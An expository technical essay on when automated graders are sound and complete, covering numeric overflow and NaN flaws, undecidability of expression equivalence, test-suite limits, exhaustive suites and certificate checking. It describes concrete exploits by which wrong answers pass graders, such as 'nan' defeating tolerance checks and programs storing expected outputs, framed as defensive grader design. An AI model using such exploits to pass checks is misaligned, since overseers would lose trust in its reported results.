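In Java, 32-bit integers wrap round when a result is too large. The coin grader that checks *a* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ 0 is sound for unbounded integers, but its Java version accepts 858,993,465 coins of 5 and one coin of 8. Their total is 2³² + 37, which wraps round to 37.

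The usual 64-bit floating-point format can't represent 9,007,199,254,740,993, so a program that reads this number rounds it to 9,007,199,254,740,992. If the correct answer is 9,007,199,254,740,992, a grader that converts submissions to this format before testing for exact equality will accept 9,007,199,254,740,993. Many written numbers round to the same stored value, so checking the grader on every stored value can miss errors that happen when it reads an answer.

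The format also includes a value called NaN, "not a number", and every size comparison with it is false. Suppose a grader converts the answer with Python's `float` function and rejects it if its distance from the key is greater than some tolerance. The answer "nan" then passes on every question. If the programmer instead writes "accept if the distance is at most the tolerance", the same answer fails. The two rules are equivalent for real numbers, so a solver for real arithmetic would never find this error.

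A tolerance is harmless if the task itself allows approximations, because *S* then includes nearby values. If the task requires an exact integer, we can ask for which keys a tolerance does damage. Let the key *k* be a positive integer that is also unknown, and let the grader accept *x* within one part in ten thousand of *k*:

> 10,000 · |*x* − *k*| ≤ *k* and *x* ≠ *k*

We can split |*x* − *k*| into two cases with only linear conditions, so the formula is in Presburger arithmetic. A solver can return *k* = 10,000 and *x* = 10,001. If we add *k* < 10,000, the formula is unsatisfiable, because two different integers are at least 1 apart. This one proof covers every key below 10,000 and explains the jump at 10,000 that Xin measured.

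Exact comparison can be hard even for a single answer. The sums √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 differ by about 0.0002, so a grader that tolerates a difference this small would treat them as equal. More digits would separate these two, but nobody has proved that a program can always quickly compare a sum of square roots with a whole number. Schaefer and colleagues list this as an open problem, although many researchers expect a fast method to exist. The problem affects any task that asks for a route shorter than a given length through points in the plane, because the distances between points are square roots.

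### Answers that are expressions

If a task asks for the derivative of *x*², the key may be 2*x*, but *x* + *x* is also correct. A grader of expressions therefore has to decide whether the answer and the key define the same function, meaning that their difference is zero for every *x*. For polynomials, the grader can expand the difference and collect equal powers. The answer and the key define the same function exactly when every term cancels.

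Some trigonometric expressions have an equally simple test. *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2025) studies expressions built by adding, subtracting and multiplying rational numbers, *x*, and the sines and cosines of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on. If we replace each cos² by 1 − sin² until no cosine appears more than once in a product, equal expressions give the same result. For example, cos⁴*x* − sin⁴*x* becomes (1 − sin²*x*)² − sin⁴*x*, which expands to 1 − 2 sin²*x*. A grader that uses this method is sound and complete for these expressions.

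For a slightly richer language, no exact grader exists. Daniel Richardson proved this in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). Let *E* be the smallest class of real functions that contains the constants 1, π and log 2 and the functions *x*, sin *x* and *eˣ*, and that is closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition (putting one function inside another). The theorem has two parts:

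1. No algorithm can decide, for every function in *E*, whether it is positive for some *x*. The same holds for whether it is zero for some *x*.
2. If the class also contains the absolute value |*x*|, no algorithm can decide, for every function in it, whether it is zero for *all* *x*.

The second part follows from the first. If *f*(*x*) is positive, then *f*(*x*) + |*f*(*x*)| is 2*f*(*x*), and otherwise it is 0. So *f* + |*f*| is zero everywhere exactly when *f* is never positive. According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), including the absolute value made the result somewhat controversial at the time. But excluding it doesn't avoid the result if expressions can contain square roots, because √(*x*²) = |*x*|.

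The first part now rests on Hilbert's tenth problem, though Richardson used an earlier result about equations with exponentials. Poonen sketches a proof that starts from a polynomial *p* with integer coefficients and forms the expression

> −2 + 4*p*² + *G* · (sin²π*x*₁ + ... + sin²π*xₙ*)

where *G* is another polynomial, always positive and growing very fast. At an integer solution of *p* = 0, all the sines vanish and the value is −2. At any other row of integers, *p*² is at least 1, so the value is at least 2. Between integers, the sines are not all zero, and *G* makes the last term large enough to keep the value above 1 unless a solution is very close. The expression therefore becomes negative somewhere exactly when *p* = 0 has an integer solution. A further step replaces the *n* unknowns by functions of a single *x*.

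Later proofs needed fewer functions and constants. Laczkovich recounts that *eˣ* and log 2 became unnecessary once Matiyasevich had settled Hilbert's tenth problem. A later paper, *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, also removes π. Sine is still needed in some form, because the problems are decidable for polynomials alone.

Unlike the earlier examples with a fixed numerical key, Richardson's theorem affects the grading of single answers. Suppose the key is 2*x* and a submission can be any expression in Richardson's language with absolute values. The answer 2*x* + *f* + |*f*| is correct exactly when *f* is never positive. A grader that always stops and makes no mistakes could therefore decide whether *f* is ever positive, which no algorithm can do. So every grader that always stops must reject some correct answers or accept some wrong ones. Poonen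 mentions that automatic homework graders face this problem.

No grader for this task is both sound and complete, even with unlimited running time. If two of these expressions differ, they differ at some fraction, because the functions are continuous. A program that evaluates both at more and more fractions, with more and more digits, will eventually find such a fraction, so every wrong answer can be confirmed as wrong. If a grader accepted exactly the correct answers, running it alongside this program would decide whether any two of these expressions are equal, which is impossible.

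A grader can still be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, if we let it reject some correct ones. It accepts an answer only if valid rewriting steps turn it into the key within the time limit. Comparing the expressions at sample points can show that an answer is wrong, but can't prove that it is right. Every rewriting rule must hold for all values that *x* can take. For example, simplifying √(*x*²) to *x* fails for negative *x*, so a grader that uses this rule would accept *x* when the key is √(*x*²).

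Expressions without a variable, such as log 2 + √3, are a separate case. *What is a closed-form number?* describes a later procedure by Richardson that tests whether a number built from exponentials, logarithms and roots of polynomials is zero. Its verdict is correct whenever it stops, and it always stops if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Calcium* (2020), which presents a software library for exact arithmetic, says that apparently nobody has implemented the procedure in full. It also warns that nested exponentials can require enormous precision. For instance, exp(−exp(−exp(5))) is smaller than 1 by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶⁵, so a grader that uses ordinary floating point would accept it when the correct answer is 1.

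### What rule-based checkers get wrong

Recent measurements of rule-based checkers for mathematics show many more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. The percentages in the table have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

| Evidence | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues: one model's answers to 500 mathematics questions | 52 | 0 |
| Gupta and Joshi: average results on mathematics | 7% to 14% of correct answers | At most 1% of accepted answers |
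| Gupta and Joshi: average results on general science | 42% to 65% of correct answers | No figure given |
| Gupta and Joshi: an audit of 226,000 rejected responses | 38.5% of the rejected responses were correct | Outside the audit |
| Xin: off-by-one answers given to four graders | Not applicable | None for three graders, 206 of 1,287 for the fourth |

Undecidability causes almost none of these rejections. In one case from Cai and colleagues, the checker rejected 0.028672 because the key was 448/15625, although the two are exactly equal and a few lines of code can confirm it. One of Xin's graders, which tidies both texts and compares them, rejected 35.1% of correct answers whose square roots had been rewritten. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrong rejections to words in the answer or the key, which the rules can't interpret. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers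 reject correct answers more often as the model producing them becomes stronger, so the problem grows during training.

We would expect few wrong acceptances from programs that mostly compare texts or numbers exactly. But the low counts don't prove that any of the checkers is sound, because 500 ordinary answers may not include one that exposes a fault as narrow as the tolerance error.

Efforts to reduce wrong rejections can introduce wrong acceptances. *TinyV* uses a small language model to recheck answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step, but point out that nobody has reported how often the model accepts wrong answers.

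## Graders that run submitted programs on tests

Most graders of programming tasks run the submitted program on a list of inputs and compare each output with the expected one. The answers here are programs, so the answer space *A* contains every text the grader will try to run.

### Why a finite suite fails for arbitrary programs

Suppose the task is to double a whole number, and the test suite consists of the inputs 0, 2 and 5. The grader accepts any program that returns 0, 4 and 10, including this one:

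> If the input is 0, return 0. If it is 2, return 4. If it is 5, return 10. Otherwise return 1.

A program that looks up the expected outputs in a stored table can pass every test and be wrong on every untested number, so a grader that relies on those tests is unsound. Such a program can defeat any finite test suite that omits an input for which some output would be wrong. Adding tests only makes the table longer. A correct program with one added line that returns a wrong output for an untested input would also pass.

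This may look like another case of undecidability, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary submitted program is correct. But the soundness of the grader is a different question, and an easy one. If any program may be submitted and some input is left untested, the grader is unsound. (The only exceptions are suites that no program can pass, for instance because they demand two different outputs for the same input.)

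Keeping the tests secret doesn't change this, because the wrong program is in *A* whether or not anyone knows how to write it. Choosing each test in response to earlier outputs doesn't help either. If the grader accepts a correct program, it does so after finitely many runs, so we can make the program wrong on an input that those runs didn't use. The grader then gets the same outputs and accepts the changed program. This argument covers every grader that always stops and learns about a submission only by running it. If the grader draws its tests at random, some draws will miss the changed input.

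If there are finitely many inputs, the grader can test them all, but even for a 32-bit input this takes over an hour per submission. Testing every input rules out wrong answers only if the submitted program has no hidden inputs, such as a clock.

Wrong programs do pass the test suites that developers use. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit in which 25% to 28.5% of coding tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

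We can prove that a grader that runs programs on tests never accepts a wrong one only if we restrict which programs it can receive. An exhaustive test suite is a finite set of tests such that every wrong program in a stated class fails at least one. Such suites exist for some infinite classes, including polynomials of limited degree, machines with a limited number of states, and sorting networks.

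### Polynomials of limited degree

Suppose a submission to the doubling task can only be a polynomial of degree at most 2, such as 3*x*² − *x* + 1. Then no wrong submission can pass the tests 0, 2 and 5. If a submission passes, the difference between it and 2*x* is a polynomial of degree at most 2 that is zero at 0, 2 and 5. Each zero *r* contributes a factor *x* − *r*, so a polynomial of degree at most 2 has at most two zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The difference has three zeros, so it is zero everywhere, and the submission is 2*x*.

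If the submission and the correct answer are both polynomials of degree at most *d*, testing any *d* + 1 different points is enough to prove they are equal, but *d* points are too few. For example, when the correct answer is 2*x*, the submission *x*² passes the tests at 0 and 2. If we allowed degree 3, the submission 2*x* + *x*(*x* − 2)(*x* − 5) would pass the tests at 0, 2 and 5.

This argument assumes exact arithmetic. With 32-bit integers that wrap around, 2³¹ · *x* is zero for every even *x*, so a polynomial of degree 1 can have two billion zeros. A grader that tested only 0, 2 and 4 would accept (2 + 2³¹) · *x*, which is wrong for every odd number. Testing the consecutive numbers 0, 1, ..., *d* avoids this problem for polynomials with integer coefficients, because their values at *d* + 1 consecutive numbers determine all later values using only addition and subtraction.

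With *n* variables and degree at most *d* in each, the exhaustive suite is a grid of (*d* + 1)ⁿ points, containing every combination of *d* + 1 values for each variable. Take two variables *x* and *y*, and suppose the difference between a submission and the correct polynomial is zero on the whole grid. If we fix *x* at one of its grid values, the difference becomes a polynomial in *y* with *d* + 1 zeros, so all its coefficients are zero. These coefficients are polynomials in *x* of degree at most *d*, and they are zero at all *d* + 1 grid values of *x*, so they are zero everywhere. Repeating this step extends the proof to more variables.

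We can't leave out any point of the grid. For instance, the polynomial *xy* is 1 at (1, 1) but zero at the other three points whose coordinates are 0 or 1. *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* (Bishnoi, Clark and colleagues, 2015) gives a polynomial for every point of every such grid that is nonzero at that point and zero at all the others.

For ten variables and degree at most 3 in each, the grid has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 points. If the total degree (the largest sum of exponents in any term) is also at most 3, it is enough to test the 286 points whose coordinates are non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most 3.

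Random tests need far fewer points than the full grid, but they have a small probability of error. Let *f* be a polynomial of total degree *D* that is not zero everywhere, and choose each coordinate of a point independently and uniformly from a finite set *V* of numbers. According to the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, *f* is zero at this point with probability at most *D*/|*V*|, where |*V*| is the size of *V*.

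For one variable, this follows from the limit on the number of zeros. For more, write *f* as a polynomial in the last variable, and let *e* be the highest power of that variable. The coefficient of this power is a polynomial in the other variables with total degree at most *D* − *e*, so it is zero at the chosen values with probability at most (*D* − *e*)/|*V*|. If it isn't zero, substituting those values into *f* leaves a polynomial of degree *e* in the last variable, which is zero with probability at most *e*/|*V*|. So *f* is zero with probability at most the sum of these two bounds, *D*/|*V*|.

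In the example with a million grid points, the total degree is at most 30. If *V* contains 3,000 numbers, a wrong submission passes one random test with probability at most 1%, and ten independent tests with probability at most 10⁻²⁰. The grader is still unsound, because some draws would let a wrong submission through. But the bound holds for each wrong submission, so unlike a false-acceptance rate measured on a sample of answers, it doesn't depend on which answers a model tends to give.

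The bound holds only if the grader draws new points after it receives each submission. If it draws ten points once and uses them throughout training, some wrong polynomials pass all ten tests every time.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published a bound of this kind for program testing in 1978. Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, recalls that they wrote for software engineers and wanted to show that far fewer than (*d* + 1)ⁿ evaluations are enough. They stated the result in running text, not as a formal lemma. Jack Schwartz and Richard Zippel presented similar results at the same conference in 1979, and the lemma is now named after them. *Feasibly Constructive Proof of Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2024) traces it to a 1922 result by Øystein Ore about finite fields.

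The bounds differ. In the version that Bishnoi and colleagues attribute to DeMillo, Lipton and Zippel, *d* is the limit on the degree in each variable, and the number of zeros is at most |*V*|ⁿ − (|*V*| − *d*)ⁿ. If *V* is the set of integers from 0 to 9, this bound is 19 for the polynomial *xy*, which is the exact number of zeros, while the Schwartz–Zippel bound is 20. For *x* + *y*, the Schwartz–Zippel bound is 10 and the other is 19.

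### Machines with a limited number of states

A Mealy machine is a finite automaton that produces an output for every symbol it reads. Suppose the task is to build one that reads the symbols a and b and always outputs 1 if the number of a's so far is odd, and 0 if it is even. A correct machine needs two states:

| State | On reading a | On reading b |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | output 1, go to Odd | output 0, stay |
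| Odd | output 0, go to Even | output 1, stay |

A test is a sequence of symbols. The grader resets the submitted machine, feeds it the sequence and compares every output with the correct one. If machines can have any number of states, no finite set of tests can catch every wrong machine, because a machine can count symbols and give wrong outputs only after it has read more symbols than the longest test contains.

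If submissions have at most *m* states, the W-method gives an exhaustive suite. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed it independently in the 1970s, and Chow published his version in 1978. It starts from a correct machine with *n* states, no two of which behave alike, and has three steps:

1. Choose a set *P* of sequences that together lead to every state of the correct machine. Here *P* contains the empty sequence, which leads to Even, and a, which leads to Odd.
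2. Choose a set *W* of sequences whose outputs distinguish any two states. Here the single sequence b is enough, since the output is 0 in Even and 1 in Odd.
3. Form every test that consists of a sequence from *P*, then any sequence of at most *m* − *n* + 1 symbols, then a sequence from *W*.

For *m* = 2, the middle part is empty or a single symbol. If we drop tests that begin a longer test, three remain: bb, aab and abb. Their correct outputs are 00, 100 and 111.

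*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) includes a proof that the method works. Suppose a machine with at most *m* states passes every test. The outputs for *W* show that the sequences in *P* lead it to *n* different states. At most *m* − *n* other states remain, so any state the machine can enter is at most *m* − *n* symbols away from one of these *n* states. Adding one more symbol tests every transition out of every state the machine can enter. The outputs for *W* then show which state of the correct machine matches the state each transition leads to. So every transition gives the right output and leads to the right state, and the machine is correct on sequences of any length.

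The suite for two states can miss a wrong machine with three states. Suppose a machine is correct until it has read two a's, then enters an extra state in which it outputs 0 for every symbol. It passes the tests bb, aab and abb, but its last output on aaa is 0 instead of 1. The suite for *m* = 3 detects the error with the test aaab.

In this example, the suite has 3 tests for *m* = 2 and doubles with each additional state, reaching about 3.1 million tests for *m* = 22. With *p* input symbols, the worst-case total length of the tests is proportional to *n*³ · *p*^(*m* − *n* + 1), according to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016). Testing is therefore practical even when the correct machine is large, but not when submissions are allowed many more states than they need.

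Later methods use fewer sequences to identify each state. One of them, the HSI method, always produces a subset of the W-method's tests, but the test suite still grows exponentially with *m* − *n*.

The proof also assumes that the grader requires the outputs to match exactly. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that the W-method can miss wrong machines if the grader also accepts similar outputs. If an output is close enough to the correct outputs of two different states, it doesn't show which state the machine is in. The sequences in *W* must therefore separate any two states strongly enough that no output would be accepted for both.

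Fewer tests can be enough if the task demands less than full agreement with the reference machine. In an example from *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021), four tests establish that a three-state machine meets a particular requirement. On a fifth test, aaa, the machine's third output is 1, while the reference machine's is 0. The machine is therefore a wrong answer only if the designer defined *S* by the reference machine rather than by the requirement.

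### Sorting networks

A comparator network sorts numbers on *n* wires with a fixed list of comparators. The comparator (*i*, *j*), with *i* < *j*, compares the numbers on wires *i* and *j* and puts the smaller on wire *i*. *An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem* (2017) gives the four-wire network (1,2); (3,4); (2,4); (1,3); (2,3). On the input 1010, the first comparator produces 0110 and the second produces 0101. The next two change nothing, and the last produces 0011.

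A sorting network is a network that sorts every input. There are infinitely many inputs, but by the 0–1 principle it is enough to test those made up of zeros and ones. The principle holds because a comparator's output depends only on which number is larger. So if we replace every number at or above some threshold with 1 and every smaller number with 0, the zeros and ones travel along the same wires as the numbers they replaced.

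For example, the network (1,2); (2,3) turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, which has the 2 before the 1. Replacing each number that is at least 2 with 1, and the rest with 0, turns the input into 1, 1, 0 and the output into 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order. The same method works for any failure if we choose a threshold that separates two numbers in the wrong order. So a network that fails on some input also fails on an input of zeros and ones.

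There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and *n* + 1 of them are already sorted. Comparators leave a sorted input unchanged, so testing the other 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 is enough. That means 26 inputs for five wires and 65,519 for 16 wires, compared with about 21 trillion orderings of 16 different numbers.

None of the 26 inputs is redundant. Parberry recalls in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* that for every unsorted input of zeros and ones, some network sorts all the others and fails only on that one. For three wires, the unsorted inputs are 100, 010, 110 and 101, and the network (1,2); (2,3) sorts all of them except 110. A grader that tested only the other three would accept this incorrect network.

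One test with distinct numbers can replace several 0–1 tests, because each threshold turns the numbers into a different row of zeros and ones. For five wires, nine well-chosen orderings of the numbers 1 to 5 replace all 26 of the 0–1 tests. Fewer than nine are not enough, because nine of the unsorted rows have exactly two ones, and each ordering covers only one row with exactly two ones.

The number of tests still grows exponentially with *n*. Parberry proves that verifying a sorting network is coNP-complete, even for networks that use only slightly more layers of comparators than necessary. So unless P = NP, no method is fast for all networks.

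### Putting the restriction in the answer format

These suites are exhaustive only if every submission belongs to the stated class. A grader that receives ordinary code and runs it on the 26 inputs is unsound, even if the task description asks for a sorting network. A program could count the ones in its input and return that many ones, preceded by enough zeros to match the input's length. It would pass all 26 tests, but given 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, it would return 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

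The answer format has to restrict submissions to comparator networks, because Rice's theorem also rules out a general check for whether submitted code behaves like one. The grader should accept only a list of wire pairs, use a strict parser to check that each pair consists of two wire numbers in increasing order, and carry out the comparisons itself. An answer in this format can't detect a test input and treat it differently.

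For polynomials, the format can be a list of coefficients or a formula that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A formula with at most five multiplications has degree at most 2⁵ = 32, so 33 tests are enough if it has one variable. For Mealy machines, the format can be a table with at most *m* rows. Limiting an ordinary program's memory also limits its number of states, but even four bytes allow 2³² states, so the W-method would need far too many tests.

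Restricting the form of submissions can make a grader incomplete, meaning that it rejects some correct answers. If the task is to sort five numbers by any method, a grader that takes only wire pairs rejects every correct program in Python.

When answers must follow a restricted format, the grader can often check them without running tests. It can compare coefficients with a key, form the product of two machines as in the inclusion test, or give a network to a SAT solver. Tests are better when the structure is hard to analyze. For example, the product (*x*₁ + *y*₁)(*x*₂ + *y*₂)...(*x*₃₀ + *y*₃₀) has about a billion terms when expanded, but evaluating it at a random point takes only 30 additions and 29 multiplications.

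The W-method is most useful for a machine that the grader can't inspect, such as a chip or a remote service. No format enforces the limit *m* on such a machine, so somebody has to justify the limit another way. If the machine has more than *m* states, it can pass every test and still be wrong.

### The theory of adequate test sets

In the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers in software testing asked when passing a test shows that a program is correct. Edsger Dijkstra had claimed in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A suite that tests every possible input is an exception. Whether a smaller suite can also show correctness depends on which wrong programs it has to catch. The table applies when all the programs halt on every input and a correct program is available for comparison.

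| The suite must catch | Does a finite suite exist? | Can one algorithm always compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong program | No | |
| Every wrong program up to a given length | Yes | No |
| One given program, if it is wrong | Yes | No |
| The wrong programs in a finite list, if equivalence is decidable for them | Yes | Yes |

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart (1975) studied criteria for choosing tests, such as "run every statement at least once". *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, describes two properties that Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion to have. A criterion is reliable if a program passes either all of the test sets that meet it or none of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that meets the criterion can reveal it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing a single test set that meets it proves the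 program correct. If the program had an error, it would fail some test set that meets the criterion, because the criterion is valid, and therefore all of them, because the criterion is reliable.

The criterion "run every statement" does not have both properties, because it is not reliable for the program that returns *x*² in the doubling task. That program has only one statement, so the tests 2 and 3 each run all of it, but it passes the test 2 and fails the test 3.

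Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand objected in 1980 that reliability and validity are not independent, because every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no permitted test set reveals. If that is the program's only error, the program passes every permitted test set, which makes the criterion reliable.

William Howden (1976) showed that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for all programs. Every program has a suitable test set. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is correct, any test will do. The difficulty is finding the input on which a wrong program fails. Suppose the task is to return 1 on every input, and the submission computes Matos's function, which returns 0 only at the step where a given machine halts. The submission is correct exactly when the machine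 never halts, so an algorithm that always produced a suitable test set would solve the halting problem.

This explains why textbooks describe the problem as undecidable. Pezzè and Young (2007), in *Test Case Selection and Adequacy Criteria*, call it provably undecidable whether a suite is adequate, meaning that any program that passes it is correct. That is true for a suite meant to test one particular program. But a grader's suite has to work for every program that might be submitted, and if that includes all programs, we already know that it doesn't.

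Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin (1982) examined two notions of what it means for tests to demonstrate correctness, and related both to program equivalence, the question of whether two programs always return the same outputs. According to Bergadano and Gunetti's *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, the first notion uses tests to compare a program with a correct one. The second uses a set of alternative programs, at least one of which is correct, and requires the tests to distinguish the given program from every alternative that behaves differently.

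For a grader, we can take the reference solution as the given program and the possible submissions as the alternatives. A test set that is adequate in the second sense is then an exhaustive suite.

If an algorithm can compute an adequate test set, we can decide whether the reference solution is equivalent to a given alternative by running both programs on the tests. They are equivalent exactly when all their outputs agree. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) proves this implication. So when equivalence is undecidable, no algorithm can compute an adequate test set in every case.

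Conversely, if the list of alternatives is finite and we can decide equivalence for them, we can build an exhaustive suite. For each program on the list that is not equivalent to the reference solution, we try inputs until the outputs differ, and we add that input to the suite. Bergadano and Gunetti avoid going through the whole list. Their method uses machine learning to find an alternative that agrees with the given program on all tests so far, adds an input that distinguishes the two, and repeats this until no non-equivalent alternative fits the tests. Since equivalence is undecidable for the general programs they consider, their implementation stops searching for a difference after a time limit, so its suites are not guaranteed to be exhaustive.

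If submissions are limited to 1,000 characters, there are only finitely many possible programs, so a finite suite can catch every wrong one by including an input on which it fails. Storing the expected outputs no longer defeats every suite, because a program that short can't hold a long enough table, or even name every possible untested input. But no algorithm can compute such a suite for every length limit, since it would again solve the halting problem. The largest inputs in these suites also grow faster than any computable function of the limit. In practice, a length limit helps very little, because one extra line can still make a correct program fail on an input that an ordinary suite doesn't test.

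Budd and colleagues also looked for classes of programs in which a few tests are enough. One class consists of short LISP programs that only take apart nested pairs and recombine the pieces. If every item in the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. For programs that take apart and recombine no more than necessary, a single such test is exhaustive, provided they return a result on it.

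Another class is decision tables, which list the actions to take for each combination of answers to yes-or-no conditions. With 20 conditions there are about a million combinations. If the table has ten rules, each with different actions, 400 tests or fewer are enough, two for each answer that a rule requires to a condition. The proof assumes that exactly one rule applies to each input and that the output shows which. If two rules can have the same actions, the tests may not be enough. Budd and colleagues give two four-condition tables that agree on eight tests chosen by the same method but differ on another input.

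For ordinary code, mutation testing relies on the "competent programmer hypothesis", the assumption that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. Tests then only have to rule out programs with small changes, called mutants. The assumption is reasonable for a professional's first draft, but soundness has to cover every program the grader can receive, including a table of stored outputs, which is not close to any correct program.

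## Graders that require a proof with the answer

A grader that only runs submitted code on tests can't be sound for ordinary programs, and a grader that looks for a proof itself may search forever. A grader can avoid both problems by requiring a certificate, extra data submitted with the answer that lets a simple checker confirm the answer is correct.

If *w* is the certificate submitted with the answer *x*, the checker *C* is sound if the following holds:

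> For every *x* in *A* and every *w*, if *C* accepts *x* with *w*, then *x* is in *S*.

The grader rejects any answer whose certificate is faulty or missing. We choose one short program and prove one theorem about it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because we no longer have to judge an arbitrary grader.

### Certificates that a few lines of code can check

| Claim | Certificate | What the checker does |
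|---|---|---|
| 8,633 is composite | 89 and 97 | Multiplies them |
| A Boolean formula can be made true | A value for each variable | Evaluates the formula |
| The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6 | −1 and 3 | Tests two divisions and one equation |

In the last row, the question is a pair of positive integers *a* and *b*, the answer is a number *g*, and the certificate is a pair of integers *s* and *t*. The checker accepts if *g* is positive, *g* divides both *a* and *b*, and *g* = *s* · *a* + *t* · *b*. For *a* = 84 and *b* = 30, the answer is 6 and the certificate is *s* = −1 and *t* = 3, since 6 = −1 · 84 + 3 · 30.

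To prove this checker sound, suppose it accepts, and let *d* be any common divisor of *a* and *b*. Then *d* divides *s* · *a* + *t* · *b*, which equals *g*, so *d* is at most *g*. Since *g* is also a common divisor, it is the greatest one.

The proof uses only the conditions that the checker tests. It doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on how anyone found *s* and *t*, so it covers infinitely many questions and answers, whatever certificate a model submits. For 84 and 30, the wrong answer 3 passes both divisions, but no certificate can make the checker accept it, because 84*s* + 30*t* is always a multiple of 6. The checker is also complete, since an extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds *s* and *t* for every pair.

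The proof assumes exact integers. If the checker uses 32-bit integers that wrap around, it accepts 1 as the greatest common divisor of 9 and 3, with *s* = 0 and *t* = −1,431,655,765.

### Certifying algorithms and proofs of unsatisfiability

In *Certifying algorithms* (2011), Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer developed this idea into a general way of writing software. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every output, which a checker uses to confirm that the output is correct. For example, a program might have to determine whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It returns such a colouring if there is one, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which can't be coloured that way. The user has to trust only the checker, because a bug in the algorithm can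 lead to a missing or faulty certificate but can't make the checker accept a wrong answer.

Evidence that something does *not* exist is often longer. A SAT solver can prove that a formula has no solution by submitting a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". Take this formula:

> (*a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)

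A proof needs two lines:

1. *a* is true. Otherwise the first clause would require *b* to be true and the second would require it to be false.
2. Contradiction. With *a* true, the third clause requires *b* to be true and the fourth requires it to be false.

The checker confirms each line by assuming the line is false and working out the values this forces until they conflict. Any values that satisfy the formula must also satisfy every confirmed line. No values satisfy a contradiction, so if the checker confirms one, no values satisfy the formula. The checker is therefore sound for formulas and proofs of any length.

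Solvers for large problems use richer proof formats, and researchers have verified checkers for them in proof assistants. One such checker, cake_lpr (Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen, 2021), has a soundness proof that extends to the machine code that runs. The proofs these checkers read can be enormous. In 2016, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem about colouring whole numbers with a SAT proof of about 200 terabytes.

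### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied certificates to programs from untrusted sources. The computer that will run the program publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program must never access memory outside its own area. The program's author submits machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The receiving computer calculates a formula from the code that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this formula.

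If someone tampers with the code in transit, either the proof no longer matches the code and the computer rejects the program, or the proof still matches and the altered program is also safe. Every safe program counts as correct here, even a useless one, so a program that stops immediately would pass.

### Proof assistants as graders

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. When a proof assistant is used as a grader, the task is a formal statement, the answer is a proof of that statement, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks whether the proof is valid.

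*Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that in Lean, a statement is a type, a proof is a program of that type, and checking the proof means type-checking the program. A proof of "if *P*, then *P*" is a function that takes a proof of *P* and returns it. A proof of a statement about every whole number *n* is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof for that *n*. The kernel confirms from the function's text that the result always has the required type, without running the function on every number, so one finite check covers infinitely many cases.

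People and models usually write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to construct the proof. The software that runs them is large, but the kernel rejects any invalid proof it constructs, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) notes. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verdicts on individual tactics as well as on the whole proof. A tactic that causes no error counts as a valid step even when the proof fails, so a valid step is not evidence that the theorem has been proved.

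### Proofs about kernels

A kernel is sound if the underlying theory proves no false statements and the program accepts only derivations that the theory allows. Researchers have partly proved both claims.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's theory is consistent, provided that ZFC remains consistent when we add any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Lean 4 has since extended the theory, so the proof no longer applies directly.

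Lean4Lean is a second kernel, which Carneiro wrote in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it in Lean. It can check all of Lean's mathematical library and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. In the 2024 paper, Carneiro proved basic properties of the typing rules, but the correctness of the kernel still depended on conjectures. One of them is that any two types of the same expression are equal. He had published a proof of this earlier, then found an error in one of its lemmas.

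*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) presents a type-checker for Rocq, with a proof that it is correct and complete for a formal description of Rocq's theory. (The project is now called MetaRocq.) But as *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) points out, the proof assumes normalization, which means that every computation inside the theory ends.

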